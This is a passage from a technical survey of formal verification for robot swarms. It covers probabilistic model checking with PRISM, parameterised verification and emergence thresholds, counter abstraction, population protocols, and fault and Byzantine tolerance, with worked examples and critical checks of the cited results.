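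PRISM also confirmed that energy stays above 1,900,000 with probability 1 for swarms of 100 to 500 robots. This is the firmest result because a probability of 1 does not depend on the weights, although it still depends on the averaging.

Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012) extended the work in a journal article, *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*. Dixon's 2015 slides, *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, summarise the properties checked in this line of work. One is that if there are more than n robots, average energy exceeds a given level within a set time. The property includes swarm size as a condition, which again suggests that the model covers a range of sizes.

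The slides also mention a version that replaces all the time-outs with probabilities. A robot that leaves the nest with probability 1/50 in each step rests for 50 steps on average, and the model no longer has to store how long it has been there. But resting times then vary widely, and 13% of robots would still be resting after 100 steps. Without clocks, exact counting for 100 robots again needs 4.6 million states, which is in principle few enough to calculate the chance within a run.

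### What counting leaves out

Leaving out the robots' identities does not by itself affect the verification result if all robots follow the same rule and the property treats them alike. The model cannot show whether a particular robot does all the work while another rests, but a designer rarely needs to know this. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) uses counts to verify a foraging protocol for arbitrarily large swarms.

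The greater losses come from the details a modeller removes so that counts alone determine the next step. The foraging model assumes that every searching robot has the same chance of finding food, wherever it is. This is reasonable if food is scattered evenly and the robots roam widely. Ignoring position would make no sense for the alpha algorithm, because a swarm with thirty-nine robots in forward mode and one in coherence mode has the same counts whether the straggler is about to return or is lost for ever.

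Collisions also depend on position, since two robots must be in the same place to collide. When robots pass on information, it matters which ones meet. If five robots in a swarm of 100 meet only each other, the other 95 learn nothing from them. A model based on counts can miss this because it usually assumes that any robot is equally likely to meet any other.

Averaging also removes unlikely runs. A designer can often ignore these when checking whether a swarm gains energy over several hours, but they may be the only runs that matter for a safety property such as "the swarm never runs out of energy".

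### Starting from the property

Model checking can also guide the design of a swarm. Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012) proposed a four-phase method in *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*. The developer first writes down the properties the swarm should have, then builds a model and improves it until a model checker confirms that it has them. Using the model as a guide, the developer next programs simulated robots, and finally real ones. If the simulation or the robots behave differently from the model, the developer corrects the model. The step from model to robot program still relies on the developer's skill.

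Their example is a swarm that has to gather on one of two black spots in a white arena. Either spot can hold all the robots, which have no map and don't know where the others are. The main property is that the whole swarm is on one spot within 1,000 seconds:

P=? [F≤1000 (a = N or b = N)]

Here a and b are the numbers of robots on the two spots and N is the size of the swarm. A second property requires that a complete group, once formed, stay together for at least 10 seconds with probability at least 0.67. The model has only three states per robot (on the first spot, on the second, or elsewhere) and no time-outs, so a swarm of 50 has 1,326 possible combinations of counts. PRISM calculated each probability for fixed settings, so these values do measure chance within a run.

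In the first design, a robot stopped on reaching a spot and then left with a fixed probability in each step. This failed the second property at every size. The reason is easy to see for ten robots, where the best leaving probability was 0.05. If a step lasts one second, the chance that none of the ten leaves for ten seconds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. In the second design, a robot's chance of staying grew with the number of robots it sensed nearby. The second property then held at all three sizes, and the results for the first improved greatly:

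| Robots | First design, model | Second design, model | Second design, simulation | Second design, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 of 100 runs | not needed |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 of 100 runs | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.00009 | 0.25 | 2 of 100 runs | 0.01 |

The second design may leave the swarm permanently split between the two spots. For 20 robots, the best setting made the chance of staying 0.12 times the number of robots present. Nine robots on a spot would then be certain to stay, so the swarm would remain split if both spots reached nine. For 50 robots the setting was 0.10, so ten robots on each spot would be enough. This may help to explain why the probability falls to 0.25.

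The model and the simulation gave different results because Brambilla and colleagues had assumed in the model that robots move instantly and never obstruct each other. In the simulation, robots lost time avoiding collisions, and those that had stopped on a spot blocked others. Lowering the model's probability of reaching a spot from 0.0625 to 0.0475 for 20 robots, and to 0.041 for 50, brought its results close to the simulation's.

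That agreement is weak evidence for the corrected model, because the new values were chosen to produce it. The original value for 20 robots may also be wrong. The model sets this probability to the spot's share of the arena, which is 0.04 for the printed areas, not 0.0625, so an error may explain part of the gap. Such probabilities could instead be taken from simulation data, as *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) does for a different task.

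The model's probabilities were too high, but it was useful for choosing between settings. At all three sizes, the setting selected with PRISM also gave the best results in simulation. In the last phase, ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks satisfied both properties in all ten runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and the trials didn't include the larger sizes at which the model had failed. Brambilla, Dorigo and Birattari (2014) later applied the method to foraging as well.

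### Counting robots at each position

Counting the robots at each place lets a model represent their positions without distinguishing individual robots. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, 2016) uses this approach for a swarm of small aircraft that has to find a person in a disaster area and connect them to a base by radio. The aircraft have no positioning system and follow a rule inspired by army ants, which mark their paths with chemicals called pheromones.

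The aircraft fly outward from the base along a branching grid whose points are 100 metres apart. The first to reach an empty point stays there as a relay and stores a level of virtual pheromone, which passing aircraft increase and which otherwise fades. An aircraft that arrives at an occupied point flies on and chooses between two branches. If their pheromone levels are L and R, it goes left with probability

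(0.75 + L)² / [(0.75 + L)² + (0.75 + R)²]

with a correction so that points at equal distance from the base are equally easy to reach. At the base the correction has no effect. If the left branch has a newly placed relay, with a level of 0.7, and the right branch is empty, an aircraft goes left with probability 0.79. When a relay's pheromone runs out, it returns to base.

To keep the model small, Gainer and colleagues used ten-second steps and only a few pheromone levels. They launched one aircraft per step, whereas the original simulations launched one every 7.5 to 22.5 seconds, and they treated every returning aircraft as permanently landed. Even so, keeping track of positions removed most of the benefit of counting. PRISM could check every behaviour only for swarms of five, six and seven. With eight, the model was too large for a computer with 196 GB of memory. For swarms of up to 20,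 they used statistical model checking, which a later section applies to agents at work.

The main property was that an aircraft gets within 100 metres of the person in 30 minutes. Averaged over all possible locations, the results were close to those of the original simulations, with larger differences at a few swarm sizes. The probability varied widely with the person's location, from 0.04 to 0.98 for five aircraft. A rescue team could use the figures for each location to decide how many aircraft to send. Gainer and colleagues also used PRISM to calculate the average time a swarm of a given size would need to reach each location.

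The model leaves out collisions. Gainer and colleagues considered this safe because aircraft doing different tasks fly at different heights, and only 2.6% of the 7,500 aircraft in the original simulations had collided. But there were 500 trials, averaging 15 aircraft each. If each collision involved two aircraft, there were about 98 collisions, so up to one trial in five may have had a collision.

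## Verifying swarms without fixing the number of robots

Each model-checking result so far covers one swarm size or a list of sizes. A working swarm seldom stays one size, because robots break down and operators send out more. A proof for ten robots doesn't carry over to eleven, because the eleventh can create situations that can't arise with ten. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, give the example of a rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation until an eleventh joins and the formation breaks up. The alpha algorithm likewise kept two synchronous robots together but not three. Group size can also change how populations of language models behave, as a later section describes.

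Parameterised verification means proving a property for every number of agents at once. The number of agents is the parameter.

### Why no program can settle every case

A model checker could check one agent, then two, then three, and so on. Given enough time and memory, this search will eventually find a violation of a safety property if one exists at any group size. If none exists, the search never ends, and it never shows that the next size is safe.

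Apt and Kozen proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986) that parameterised verification is undecidable in general, which means that no program can give a correct yes or no answer for every system and property.

The reason is that a row of simple agents can imitate a computer. Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, sketches the argument with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that moves along it, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time according to a finite table of instructions. The argument runs as follows:

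1. Each agent plays the part of one cell. It stores the symbol in that cell, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's current control state, which determines the next instruction. This is a small, finite amount of information.
2. When the head moves, the agent sends the control state to its left or right neighbour.
3. If the machine eventually stops, it has used only a finite number of cells, say N. A group of N agents will then reach a state in which some agent holds the "stopped" control state. If the machine never stops, no group of any size will reach such a state.

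No program can always decide whether the safety property "no agent ever holds the stopped control state" is true for every number of agents. Such a program could also decide whether any given Turing machine stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The question is decidable for any single number of agents, because the group then has finitely many states, so the difficulty comes entirely from having infinitely many group sizes to check.

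Leaving the size of the space unfixed can cause the same difficulty. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that move between places on a ring, with the number of places as the parameter. Safety is undecidable if the robots act asynchronously, but decidable if they all act at the same time.

### Agents without identities

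The tape argument needs agents that can tell their left neighbour from their right. Esparza points out that this amounts to giving each agent an identity, such as a number from 1 to N. If the agents are anonymous and all run the same finite program, a checker can always decide whether some group, however large, lets an agent reach a bad state. The cost depends on how the agents communicate:

| Communication | Worst-case cost of the check |
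|---|---|
| Every message reaches every agent | Grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height |
| Shared memory with a lock | Memory exponential in the size of one agent's program |
| Meetings in pairs, with one leader from the start | Memory exponential in the size of one agent's program |
| Shared memory without a lock, with a leader from the start | NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known |
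| Meetings in pairs, all agents starting alike | Polynomial time |
| Shared memory without a lock, all agents starting alike | Polynomial time |

When all agents start in the same state and meet in pairs, the verifier begins with a set containing only that state. It adds every state that an agent can enter when two agents with states in the set meet, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. A large enough group can put any number of agents into each of these states, so some group can reach the bad state exactly when the set contains it.

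Locks prevent some faults but make it much harder to prove that others are absent, because they let identical agents produce a leader. The first agent to take the lock can write "we have a leader" into the shared memory and then behave differently. When agents interact only in pairs, any number of others in the same state can copy an agent's move, so none can become unique. Esparza also warns that in a decentralised system an agent may take the lock and leave, which blocks everyone else. Lin's coding agents caused much the same problem when they sometimes failed to release their locks.

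Research on such special cases continues. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) describes two decades of results for different means of communication, but *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes even verification as out of reach "for all but the simplest models".

### Cutoffs and emergence thresholds

One way to prove a property for every swarm size is to find a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking groups up to that size is enough to cover all larger ones. Emerson and Kahlon (2000) showed in *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* that this kind of reduction is possible for a broad class of systems made of identical processes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked the alpha algorithm for swarms of any size in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, but they later wrote that this method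 essentially forces swarms of different sizes to behave identically.

Many swarm properties appear only in large groups. For example, three robots may be too few to form a flock, while thirty are enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio defined an emergence threshold for such a property as a number t such that the property holds in every swarm of t or more robots. Any number larger than t is then also a threshold. Swarms with fewer than t robots may or may not have the property.

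The model defines a template for a single robot. A robot's state combines its square on a finite grid with a private part, such as its heading or memory. The template specifies the possible starting states, the actions available in each state and the rule for moving to the next state. That rule can depend on the robot's own state and action, the environment, and the set of actions that robots within range are performing. Because a set contains no repeats, a robot can detect that some neighbour is turning, but not how many are. A swarm of n robots is n copies of the template, all acting at once.

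### Recording which states are occupied

Kouvaros and Lomuscio represent swarms of every size with one finite model, which they adapted from Emerson and Namjoshi's *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* (1996). The property to be checked concerns a fixed number m of robots, such as two in "any two robots eventually meet". Because all the robots are alike, checking the property for robots 1 to m is enough. The model tracks these m robots exactly, and for the rest it records only which states at least one of them occupies.

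Suppose a robot can rest, search or carry food, and the property mentions one robot. One abstract state is "robot 1 is searching, and the others occupy rest and carry". It stands for every swarm in which robot 1 searches, at least one other robot rests, at least one carries, and none of the others searches. Robot 1 has three possible states and the others can occupy seven different non-empty sets of states, so the model has 3 × 7 = 21 abstract states for any number of robots. With five states per robot, it has 5 × 31 = 155, whereas the exact counting described in the previous section needed 4.6 million for 100 robots.

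The computation required now depends on how many states a robot has. On a 5×5 grid with four headings, a robot has 100 states, not counting its memory, and the other robots can occupy any of about 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) sets of those states.

The abstract model is useful because larger swarms can do everything that smaller ones can. In any run of a swarm, we can add a robot that starts in the same state as one of the unnamed robots and copies all its moves. The other robots perceive only sets of actions, so the copy changes nothing for them, and the larger swarm has the same abstract run. Larger swarms may also behave in new ways, but once a swarm is large enough to show every kind of behaviour that the property can distinguish, adding more robots doesn't affect whether the property holds.

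To find a large enough swarm size, the procedure first prunes the model's runs, because some infinite abstract runs would need infinitely many robots. For example, one robot might leave the nest at every step, with none returning, while the nest never empties. After a loop has repeated a certain number of times, further repetitions don't affect whether a temporal formula holds. This number depends on how deeply the formula's temporal operators are nested. The procedure therefore cuts each run off before any loop exceeds that number of repetitions, which leaves a finite tree of runs.

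It then counts the robots that each remaining run requires. Suppose all unnamed robots begin at rest. If some start searching in the first step while others stay, the run needs at least two robots. If the resting robots split again in the next step, at least two must have stayed behind the first time, so the run needs at least three. The procedure adds up these requirements along each run, takes the largest total and adds m for the named robots.

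The result, t, is a swarm size beyond which the property either always holds or always fails. An ordinary model checker then tests the property on a swarm of t robots. If the property holds, it also holds for every larger swarm, and t is an emergence threshold. If it fails, it fails for every larger swarm too, so no threshold exists. The method does not determine whether the property holds in swarms smaller than t.

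Kouvaros and Lomuscio show that this procedure always gives an answer (completeness) and that the answer is correct (soundness). This doesn't contradict Apt and Kozen, because their proof relies on systems that this model excludes. Robots' positions could serve as identities, but the grid has a fixed size, so a 5×5 arena could simulate a tape of at most 25 cells. Robots also can't count their neighbours, and a property can mention only a fixed number of robots, so "most robots are in the nest" is not allowed.

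Some of the restrictions are physically unrealistic. All robots must move in step, and any number of them may share a square. In a 5×5 arena, some robots must share a square if there are more than 25, so a result for every swarm size above t includes swarms that could not physically fit in the arena.

### The beta algorithm at sixteen robots and above

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried their procedure on a simplified beta algorithm, the variant of the alpha algorithm in which robots try to keep shared neighbours. When a robot loses contact with another, it counts how many of its own neighbours can still detect that robot. If fewer than β can, the robot turns round. If it doesn't turn round but has gained neighbours, it makes a random 90° turn. Otherwise it drives forward one square.

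The arena is a 5×5 grid that wraps around, the range is one square and β = 0. The property is that every robot knows that it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot, directly or through a chain of contacts. A robot "knows" something if it is true in every reachable state of the swarm in which that robot's own state is the same. The knowledge requirement doesn't affect the verdict here, because if every run from every starting position ends in permanent connection, then so does every run from any reachable state, and each robot therefore knows it.

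The procedure gave t = 16. The property is false for 16 robots, so it is false for every larger swarm, and gathering into a permanent cluster is not an emergent property of this algorithm. Simulation could not establish this for every larger swarm because it can test only finitely many sizes.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the robots "will not eventually congregate into a stable cluster". Their result supports a weaker claim, since one bad run from one starting position is enough to make the property false. If the robots may start anywhere, any swarm of two or more has such a run. For example, some robots could start in one row and the rest two rows away, all facing east. The two groups are out of range of each other and move in the same direction, so no robot gains or loses a neighbour, none turns, and they all drive east for ever. In the template model each robot's starting state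 is independent of the others', so a modeller can ensure that the swarm starts connected only by confining all the robots to a small block of squares. Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, required a connected start. If Kouvaros and Lomuscio allowed robots to start anywhere, their negative result shows only that the beta algorithm doesn't bring separated groups together, not that it fails to hold a group together.

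The choice of β raises another doubt, because under the rule as printed, robots would never turn back with β = 0. The rule makes a robot turn back when fewer than β neighbours can detect the lost one, and the number of neighbours can't be below zero. The full encoding, which was published online, may have used "at most β" instead.

The final check is also large, since sixteen robots with 100 states each have 10³² combined states. Dixon and colleagues needed an hour or more for some checks of only three robots. A checker can find a bad run without searching every state, but confirming that the property holds would have required searching them all. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not yet implemented the procedure in a tool, and they report no running time for the 16-robot check.

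### Bounds on probability for swarms of any size

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) extends the occupied-state idea to robots that act probabilistically, building on the pair's 2019 work on foraging. A swarm can contain several types of robot, with any number of each. Most actions involve one robot at a time, alone or with the environment, and some involve all robots at once. The order of actions is not fixed, so a swarm of a given size is a Markov decision process, and the tool calculates the highest or lowest probability that a property holds over all strategies for choosing that order.

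The abstract model again tracks m robots exactly and records which states the others occupy. When one of these other robots leaves a state, the model has no record of whether it was the last one there. The model therefore always includes two versions of the move, one that leaves the state occupied and one that leaves it empty, and the strategy can use either.

The abstraction therefore gives an upper bound on the probability of an accident in a real swarm. Every strategy in a real swarm has a counterpart in the abstract model that uses the matching version of each move and produces the same runs with the same probabilities. The abstract model also has strategies that match no real swarm, such as sending robots out of the nest for ever without emptying it. These extra strategies can't lower the maximum probability of an accident, so if the maximum is 0.1 in the abstract model, it is at most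 0.1 in a real swarm of any size. The bound also covers minimum success rates, because "succeeds with probability at least 0.9" is the same as "fails with probability at most 0.1".

If the abstract maximum exceeds the limit, the excess may come from a real swarm or only from impossible strategies. The procedure doesn't distinguish between these cases and returns "fail", which means the result is inconclusive. Lomuscio and Pirovano show that the general problem for their models is undecidable, so any correct procedure must sometimes be inconclusive. They implemented their procedure in a tool called PSV-CA (Probabilistic Swarm Verifier by Counter Abstraction), which builds either the abstract model or a model of a fixed size and passes it to PRISM.

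#### Noisy sensors

In the first case study, robots move together along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a position sensor, whose reading is off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 0.2. A robot with a sensor stops when its reading is at least 20 and signals the robots without sensors to stop too. Lomuscio and Pirovano calculated the highest probability that a robot without a sensor stops outside that range.

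In fixed-size models of one to seven sensor robots, the probability rose with each added robot. The model with seven had 15,676,417 states and took the tool about 190 seconds to build and 770 seconds to check. For an unlimited number of sensor robots, the abstract model gave a bound of 1.

A simplified calculation explains the rise. At position 17 the highest possible reading is 19, so no robot stops. At position 18, one position too early, a reading of 20 has probability 0.2. If each of n sensor robots takes one independent reading there, the probability that all of them continue is 0.8ⁿ, and the probability that at least one gives a false signal is

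1 − 0.8ⁿ

This is 0.2 for one robot, 0.49 for three, 0.79 for seven and 0.99 for twenty. It approaches 1 as the number of robots grows, so no upper bound below 1 holds for every swarm size.

A bound of 1 on its own gives no information, since every probability is at most 1. Suppose a designer asks whether the robot stops outside the target with probability at most 0.9 in every swarm. The procedure returns "fail", although by the simplified calculation the property is false with 11 or more sensor robots. A designer who sees "fail" should test several fixed sizes, as Lomuscio and Pirovano did, because the trend across sizes may reveal a real fault.

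More sensors make this swarm less reliable because a single false signal is enough to stop a robot. If robots waited for signals from half of the sensor robots, a large swarm would almost never stop at position 18. The fault-tolerant algorithms in the next section use such thresholds, but occupied-state abstraction does not record the numbers needed to check them.

#### Foraging and jammed channels

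For the foraging study, robots of both types leave the nest with probability 0.5. One type searches up to two units away and finds food with probability 0.3. The other searches one unit away and finds it with probability 0.15. Lomuscio and Pirovano tested a list of limits on the probability that the swarm delivers its first food in fewer than k steps. These are the lowest limits on their list that PSV-CA proved for swarms of any size:

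| k | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at most | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Even a thousand robots can't exceed 0.25 in the first column because each step in this model is a single robot's action. A thousand robots therefore get no more actions in three steps than three robots do. These are also upper limits, which are less useful because a designer would usually want to know that food arrives with at least some probability. The abstract model had 766,977 states and took about 255 seconds to build, after which each limit took about 50 milliseconds to check.

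The third study concerns radio. Transmitters choose one of four channels at random in each round, and jammers choose channels to block. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The tool calculated upper bounds on the probability that some messages have still not arrived when the rounds run out:

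| Messages to send | 25 rounds | 35 rounds | 45 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1935 | 0.0269 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 0.5118 | 0.1326 | 0.0209 |
| 14 | 0.9940 | 0.8650 | 0.5089 |

The guarantee is useful because it covers any number of jammers. With 45 rounds, six messages get through with probability at least 0.997. The largest model had just over a million states, and the tool built and checked it in under five minutes.

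The bounds match the probability of fewer than six successes in a series of independent attempts, each with a 0.3 chance of success. This probability is 0.1935 for 25 attempts and 0.0026 for 45. The worst case is therefore one attempt per round, always on a jammed channel. An engineer could have guessed this and calculated the figures by hand, but the tool also proves that no ordering of events and no number of jammers gives a worse result.

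Lomuscio and Pirovano identify the size of the abstract model as the main limitation. It can grow exponentially with the number of states a robot has, so the robots in these studies have to be simple.

### Population protocols and the cost of certainty

Population protocols are leaderless systems in which correctness for every group size is decidable. Any number of identical agents, each with finitely many states, meet in randomly chosen pairs and change state according to fixed rules. Together they answer a yes-or-no question about their initial states. A protocol is correct if, from every starting configuration, all agents reach the right answer with probability 1 and keep it for ever. Researchers introduced the model to study networks of tiny mobile sensors, and it also describes molecules reacting in a solution.

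Esparza (2021), in *Population Protocols*, gives a protocol for deciding whether blue agents are at least as numerous as red ones. Each agent has a colour and is active or passive. All begin active. Four kinds of meeting change something:

1. Active blue meets active red. Both become passive and keep their colours.
2. Active blue meets passive red. The red agent turns blue.
3. Active red meets passive blue. The blue agent turns red.
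4. Passive blue meets passive red. The red agent turns blue.

The same argument works for any number of agents. Only the first rule changes the number of active agents, and it reduces active blue and active red by one each, so the difference between them stays constant. If red started with a majority, the active blue agents eventually run out and some active red ones remain. These can turn every passive blue agent red, and once no blue agents are left, no rule can change anything. If blue started with a majority, the second rule turns the remaining red agents blue. After a tie, the fourth rule makes all the agents the same colour.

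The fourth rule works against a red majority by turning red agents blue. Red still wins with probability 1, but it may take a very long time. If six agents start red and five blue, then after five cancellations one active red agent faces ten passive ones, at least one of them blue. When one passive agent is blue and nine are red, the next change is nine times as likely to add a blue agent as to remove the last one. Working through all the cases gives an average of about two million further changes of state before all eleven agents are permanently red. The protocol is correct for every group size, but correctness here sets no time limit, so even with eleven agents it would be useless for many purposes.

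Esparza and three colleagues proved in 2015 that a program can decide whether any population protocol is correct. They reduced the problem to the reachability problem for Petri nets. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. For a population protocol, the places are the agents' possible states, the tokens are the agents, and a meeting between two agents is a transition that moves their tokens. The reachability problem is to decide whether a net can get from one given arrangement of tokens to another.

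This problem is decidable, but solving it can take an extremely long time in the worst case. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) proved an upper bound related to the Ackermann function, and *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) proved a matching lower bound. (Vector addition systems are another way of writing Petri nets.) The Ackermann function grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. In its usual form, its value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. Checking population protocols is at least as hard as reachability, so no algorithm can be fast on all of them. Researchers are still working on better algorithms, for example in *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026).

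Restricting how agents communicate greatly reduces the computation needed for verification. *The Complexity of Verifying Population Protocols* (Esparza, Jaax and colleagues, 2019) studies protocols in which one agent observes another and only the observer changes state. If one agent can make such a move, every other agent in the same state can make it too, so the group can't control exactly how many do. Checking these protocols requires only memory polynomial in the protocol's size. In worst-case complexity, checking all the infinitely many possible starting configurations is then no harder than checking one.

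Practical tools avoid solving the general problem. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols*, Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2017) identified a class of protocols that a program can check by solving linear constraints, and built the first software to prove automatically that a protocol reaches a common answer from every starting configuration. Its successor, Peregrine 2.0, looks for a proof in stages, much like the argument above. In each stage, some kinds of meeting become permanently impossible, until only the right answer remains. The tool verifies the majority protocol in a couple of seconds and can handle protocols with up to a few dozen states and a few thousand rules. Such tools are useful even for small protocols because, in Esparza's experience, the first design is hardly ever correct.

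Population protocols assume that any two agents may meet, so they can represent robots that stay near their neighbours only if each agent's state includes its position. Including positions soon pushes the number of states per agent past a few dozen. Lomuscio and Pirovano add that translating a robot swarm into a population protocol or a Petri net takes considerable expertise, whereas PSV-CA accepts a description of each robot's behaviour in a language close to PRISM's.

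## Reaching agreement when some members are faulty or hostile

Most of the models so far assume that every robot follows its rule, but real robots break. Swarm researchers have often argued that this hardly harms a swarm, because it has many identical members and no leader to lose. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini wrote in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* that fault tolerance in swarms "comes for free", without special effort by the designer. But Winfield and Nembrini pointed out in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers assert this robustness more often than they support it with analysis.

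### Broken robots that hold the others back

A failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each part of a system can fail and works out how each failure affects the whole. Winfield and colleagues carried one out for a robot swarm that stays in radio contact, moves towards an object and surrounds it. They considered how six faults in a single robot, from a broken sensor to a total loss of power, would affect five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

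All six serious cases involve the motors or the control system. A robot whose motors fail stands still but keeps transmitting, so the others try to stay near it and are held in place. A robot that loses all power goes silent, and the others steer around it as they would any other obstacle, so this fault harms the swarm least even though it disables the robot completely. Six in 30 may understate the danger, because the count gives every fault equal weight and the motor drive is probably a robot's least reliable part.

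That last judgement comes from Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, who measured the anchoring effect with ten e-pucks. Each robot steers towards the estimated centre of the swarm when it has met no neighbour for a while. It also has a sensor that detects whether an infra-red beacon is visible, but not where it is. Robots that can see the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moves the swarm towards the beacon. The movement requires at least five robots.

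Bjerknes and Winfield made robots fail on the way and timed how long the rest took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Mean time to break free |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One robot, complete failure | 387 s |
| Two robots, complete failure | 453 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

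They then asked whether a larger swarm would be more reliable. If each robot fails with probability p and one survivor were enough, a swarm of N robots would work with probability 1 − p^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. A swarm that needs at least k working robots works with a lower probability:

P = Σ (from i = k to N) C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)^(N − i), with r = e^(−t/M)

Here r is the probability that one robot is still working at time t, C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, and M is the mean time before a robot fails. Bjerknes and Winfield set M to eight hours, a figure from a two-year study of 13 other robots. With N = 10 and k = 5, reliability drops quickly after about 100 minutes, when the swarm has travelled only about 12 metres.

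Larger swarms take longer to leave a failed robot behind, because a swarm's speed falls as 1/√N and its diameter grows as √N. The time needed is therefore proportional to N, at 87.9 seconds per robot if only the motors fail. A swarm of 40 robots needs 59 minutes. In that time each robot has an 11.5% chance of failing, so about 4.6 more robots fail on average. Bjerknes and Winfield assume from their trials that a swarm can cope with 10% failures, which is four robots here. The probability of staying within that limit is about 0.5 for 40 robots and 0.97 for ten.

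Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 10% limit is an extrapolation from trials with ten robots, and their calculation treats every failure as the worst kind. Complete failures are less harmful. In the trials, ten robots always recovered from two complete failures, and breaking free of one took 38.7 seconds per robot in the swarm. With those figures, the formula gives a swarm of 40 robots a reliability above 0.99. A robot that detected its own motor failure and switched off its signals would therefore remove most of the problem. Engineers can also act before a part fails. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that dealing with gradual faults before they hindered a swarm worked at least as well as reacting afterwards in almost all the cases tested.

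### Adding faults to a formal model

In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio put faults into the model of a robot. They copy the template for a working robot and add moves that corrupt its variables. A yes-or-no variable may flip, a number may rise or fall by one, and any variable may stick at its current value. The model checker allows for a faulty robot either misbehaving or not at every step, so a proof covers every possible sequence of the listed faults, whereas trials cover only the faults and timings that someone chose to stage. A start-up phase fixes the proportion of faulty robots, for example by admitting three working robots for each faulty one. They then use a cutoff to cover groups of any size.

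Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this method to the alpha algorithm on a 5×5 grid with α = 2. Faulty robots could fail to turn or turn the wrong way, misjudge whether they had enough neighbours, or get stuck in the wrong mode. They checked whether every working robot is in contact infinitely often. This property held with one robot in four faulty and failed with one in three. They conclude that the algorithm tolerates any share of faulty robots below 33%, but they tested no share between 25% and 33%.

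A later method computes the limit directly by labelling each state with the smallest share of faulty robots that can lead to a violation. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano used it in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* to obtain limits of 33% for the alpha algorithm, with turning faults only, and 50% for robots that carry an object together. The accompanying theorem guarantees these limits only to within 1/d, where d is a setting that they put at four for the alpha algorithm and two for carrying. So the theorem guarantees only that the alpha algorithm tolerates shares below 8%, and it guarantees nothing for carrying.

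The positive result for the alpha algorithm also conflicts with the work of Dixon and colleagues, who found that three robots could lose one another on a grid of the same size, with the same α and no faults. Kouvaros and Lomuscio start with robots that between them face every direction, which may explain the difference. Until someone reconciles the two models, the failure at one in three is easier to believe than the success at one in four.

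### Members that may do anything

A Byzantine member may behave in any way, including telling different things to different members, whereas an injected fault is chosen from a list. The term comes from a thought experiment about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, use it for any robot with unintended or inconsistent behaviour, whether the cause is dust on a sensor or a hacker.

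One such robot can defeat the usual way of agreeing on a measurement, in which each robot repeatedly averages its estimate with its neighbours'. Suppose three honest robots estimate 0.5 on average, all robots hear each other, and a fourth always reports 0.9. Each round moves the honest robots' average a quarter of the way to 0.9, so after ten rounds they are at 0.88. To limit this effect, robots can discard the F largest and F smallest values before averaging. This works if at most F robots are Byzantine, but the robots must choose F in advance, and a single robot that pretends to be several can exceed that limit.

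Agreeing on a message requires a stricter procedure. The following one, which Gabriel Bracha devised in the 1980s, lets one member broadcast a value to a group of n members, of whom at most t are Byzantine, assuming that messages between honest members eventually arrive and that a receiver always knows who sent a message. In this example, n = 4 and t = 1.

1. The sender sends its value to everyone.
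2. A member that receives a value from the sender sends everyone an "echo" of it, once.
3. A member that has echoes of the same value from three members (n − t), or "ready" messages for it from two (t + 1), sends everyone a "ready" message for that value.
4. A member that has "ready" messages for a value from three members (2t + 1) accepts it.

Members count their own messages. If the sender is honest, the three honest members all echo its value, send "ready" and accept it. The Byzantine member can add only one echo of a false value, which isn't enough.

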